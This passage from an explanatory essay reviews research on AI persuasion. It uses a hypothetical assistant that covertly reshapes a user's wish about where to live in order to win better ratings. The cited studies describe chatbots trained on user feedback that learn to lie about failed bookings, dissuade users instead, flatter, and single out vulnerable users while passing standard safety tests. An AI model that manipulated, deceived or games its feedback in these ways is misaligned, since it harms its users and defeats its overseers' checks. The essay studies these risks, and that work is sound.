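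This resembles the version of Plan B in which the assistant openly picks facts that favour staying inland. If Mara is like these participants, her impression that the assistant has been honest is poor evidence that it has been.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that persuasive AI messages changed attitudes, but that tailoring a message to the reader, or letting the reader talk with the AI, added little to the effect of one generic message. This is evidence against the common fear that an assistant would be especially persuasive because it knows its user well.

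### How long the effects last

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among the people who replied, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

More of the effect remains over shorter periods. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a chatbot argued for immigration using methods from door-to-door canvassing. It shifted people's views by 0.363 points on the study's scale at first, and 0.206 points of that shift remained five weeks later.

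These figures suggest that the timing of an assistant's rating matters a great deal. Plan B has a better expected rating than Plan A if it works more than 40% of the time. A single conversation left 48% of opponents supporting the statement, although some of them might have changed their minds anyway. If Mara's wish were as easy to change as a view on policy, and she gave her rating straight after the conversation, the assistant could get a better expected rating by changing her wish than by looking for a flat. If she gave it the following year, one conversation would probably not be enough. A wish she has had for 20 years may well be harder to change than an opinion about a policy she seldom thinks about.

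But an assistant could raise the subject again every week. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest the real-world consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

To test something closer to a long campaign, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third group used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

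Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument.

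This is the best evidence against the slow, secret version of Plan B, but the groups differed in more than secrecy. The open conversation was about persuasion from the start, while the covert chatbot had to wait for a chance to bring up economic policy, which most people probably don't discuss with a chatbot very often. Mara's assistant, by contrast, has a natural reason to talk about the coast almost every day, because she has asked it to find her a flat there.

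In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied hidden aims in this kind of everyday advice. Their 1,035 participants chose a practical question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o. In some conditions the model had a hidden aim and instructions to use manipulative tactics, and in others it had no hidden aim. The aim was either harmful, such as making the user more dependent on AI, or good for the user. The researchers also varied whether the model had information about the user's background and personality.

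Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100. For the question about investing, the belief was that putting in more money is generally beneficial, even when the risk is high. Shen and colleagues then analyzed the conversations with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, but the results did not correlate with how far people's beliefs had moved. Language models' direct predictions of the belief changes correlated moderately with the actual changes, at about 0.3 to 0.5, but some models' predictions were consistently too high and others' too low.

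So a developer who checked the assistant's messages for manipulative tactics would learn little about how much the messages had changed Mara. However, Shen and colleagues compared the detectors with the absolute size of each change, so someone who moved away from the advice counted the same as someone who moved equally far toward it.

In an earlier experiment by Sabour and others (2025), people shifted towards harmful options when they made financial and emotional decisions with the help of an AI that had a hidden manipulative objective. The AI was nearly as effective with only this objective as it was when also given explicit psychological strategies.

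### From beliefs and opinions to wants

Changing a belief can change a want, as the truthful flood warning does, but experiments on beliefs suggest that such a change might be fragile. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Later corrections reversed the rise, and instructing the AI to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories.

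If the slanted feed works the same way, somebody could undo its effect by telling Mara the truth about the coast. If she still preferred the hills afterwards, the assistant would have changed something that did not depend on false beliefs.

Some experiments come closer to measuring wants. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* reports trials in which a conversation of about six minutes moved Americans' support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points out of 100. Favouring a candidate is a preference, but it may rest on beliefs about what the candidates would do, and people can change those beliefs without changing what they want from politics.

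In Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. When participants faced a new decision about donating some four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect, so there was no sign that the AI had left people with a lasting wish to give.

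Plan B has to remove one want and create another, and removing may be easier. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an AI tried either to strengthen or to weaken people's political views in personalised conversations. It made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that it could make them more confident. If wants behave similarly, an assistant might more easily make Mara doubt that she wants the sea than make her love the hills. That could leave her with no strong wish to live anywhere, which is worse for her than Plan B's intended result.

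We can't assume that wants behave like political views. A direct test would recruit people who have a lasting desire that matters to them and randomly assign some of them to an assistant that tries to change it. Months later, researchers would ask the participants what they wanted and look at what they had done. They would then correct any false beliefs the assistant had spread and see whether the old desire came back. None of these experiments did this, and it would be hard to do well. Volunteers who knew the purpose might resist, and deceiving people about an attempt to change something they care about would be hard to justify.

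### Simulated users and trained systems

In all the experiments so far, researchers told the AI to persuade. Researchers have mainly used simulated users to study the separate question of whether a system would learn to change people because training rewards it.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated people choosing items from a recommendation system. Each simulated user's preferences could drift towards what they expected the system to show them, because those preferences would be easier to satisfy. Users with certain preferences were also more predictable by design, so a system could get more engagement from them. One system maximised engagement at each step, while another used reinforcement learning to maximise it over the long term.

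The long-term system drove users' preferences away from where they started and concentrated them in one region. The table gives three scores for the items users chose, based on the preferences they had at the time, the preferences they started with, and the "natural" preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

| System | Preferences at the time | Starting preferences | Natural preferences |
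|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, rewarded on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system scores best when judged by the preferences users have after it has influenced them, and worst when judged by their starting or natural preferences. This is the coast case with a trained system instead of an imagined one. The system in the bottom row got somewhat less engagement but satisfied users' starting and natural preferences far better.

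The researchers wrote the rule by which preferences changed. The result shows that reinforcement learning can find and use such a rule, but real people's preferences may change differently. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues also say they chose a setting in which a system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that not every real setting is like that.

Two years later, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found a similar effect with chatbots. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already had safety training and behaved almost entirely well at the start. They used four settings:

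- **Therapy.** The chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs.
- **Advice.** It learned to leave out the drawbacks of a harmful action that a user was considering, if users who went ahead would give better ratings later.
- **Politics.** It learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, even extreme ones.
- **Booking.** It learned to hide the fact that a booking had failed, usually by saying that it had succeeded.

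The booking case is especially close to Mara's. The user wants a ticket, but the chatbot's booking tool doesn't work. Because it couldn't book the ticket, the chatbot sometimes lied, and sometimes tried to make the user want the trip less, for example by asking "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" Williams and colleagues then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from booking instead, which was harder to detect.

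In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues also made only 2% of the simulated users vulnerable, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from details in their background and behaved harmfully only with them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect this. An assistant that learned the same pattern could behave well with its testers and most of its users while manipulating the few who were easiest to change.

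Mixing safety data into training did little to prevent the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, although it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. When the researchers had the chatbot write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

Another language model played the users in these experiments. Williams and colleagues argue that the simulated ratings are plausible for at least a minority of real people, but they didn't test that. Their training also covered only one or two exchanges at a time. Training over up to ten was too unstable to make the behaviour noticeably worse, so the study is evidence about quick manipulation, not a campaign lasting months. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others (2024) that used real people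 and found that models trained on human feedback can learn to mislead the people who evaluate their answers. That study used factual and coding questions, so it concerned beliefs, not wants.

### Persuasion outside the laboratory

There is little sign so far that the persuasive power measured in experiments has had large political effects. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that one campaign in the US midterm elections sent chatbot messages to voters and only 1.7% replied. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is at most about 1 in 300 of the voters targeted. Tadepalli's explanation is that people in experiments volunteer for long conversations, while voters can ignore the messages. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, agrees that persuasive ability may be harder to turn into influence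 outside a study.

Tadepalli also argues that if AI persuasion worked, there should have been a late swing to the Republicans, who paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertisements, but the Democrats did better than the polls had predicted. This is weaker evidence than the low reply rate, since many other things affect elections and the advertisements may have been bad. But the low reply rate applies only to messages people didn't ask for, and Mara already trusts her assistant enough to let it look for her home. Tadepalli also sets aside cases in which an AI controls what a platform recommends.

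### A million and a half conversations

The most direct evidence about ordinary use comes from Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*. They analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones. On a test set, over 95% of the classifications fell within one severity level of a human's. The models looked for three kinds of risk:

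- **Distorted beliefs.** The chatbot confirms a delusion, for example, or makes something up.
- **Distorted value judgements.** The user lets the chatbot decide what is right or wrong, or whether someone is a good person.
- **Distorted actions.** The user hands over personal decisions, or sends messages that the chatbot has written word for word.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with this risk. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

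These are mostly counts of what could go wrong. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that something had gone wrong, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent the chatbot's words to a partner or relative and then said things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no signs of distorted value judgements, but a person whose values had changed might well not notice, or might not come back to tell the chatbot.

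The value-judgement category measures something different from what happens to Mara, although it sounds the closest. Suppose she asks whether it would be selfish to leave her sick father, and accepts the answer. The classifier could flag that conversation even if she would have reached the same answer herself. It would miss a year of small remarks in favour of the hills, because it looked at each conversation separately. The data also differ from Plan B in that users usually took the lead, asking for the chatbot's verdict or approval, which it then gave.

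More worryingly, when Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, they found that those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average where there were signs that users had made value judgements or taken actions that weren't really their own, probably because those signs often included regret. Users can't mark a chatbot down for a distortion they haven't noticed. In an experiment by Costello and colleagues, people similarly rated the AI as more informative and collaborative when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one.

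These risks also became more common in the rated conversations over the year. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was because the models had changed, because different people were leaving ratings, or because users had become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

Many developers use a preference model, which learns to predict which answers people prefer and then scores the chatbot's answers during training. They don't usually train directly on raw thumbs-up ratings. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the chatbot to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model pick the best from larger and larger sets. If the model favoured answers that took over the user's judgement, their share of its picks should have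 risen as the sets grew, but it hardly rose or fell.

The preference model was therefore safer than the raw ratings suggest, but it didn't clearly reward the chatbot for leaving judgements to the user. The test also covered only single answers to artificial prompts. It couldn't detect whether an assistant would be rewarded for spending a winter making someone like Mara easier to please, because the preference model was never given more than one conversation at a time.
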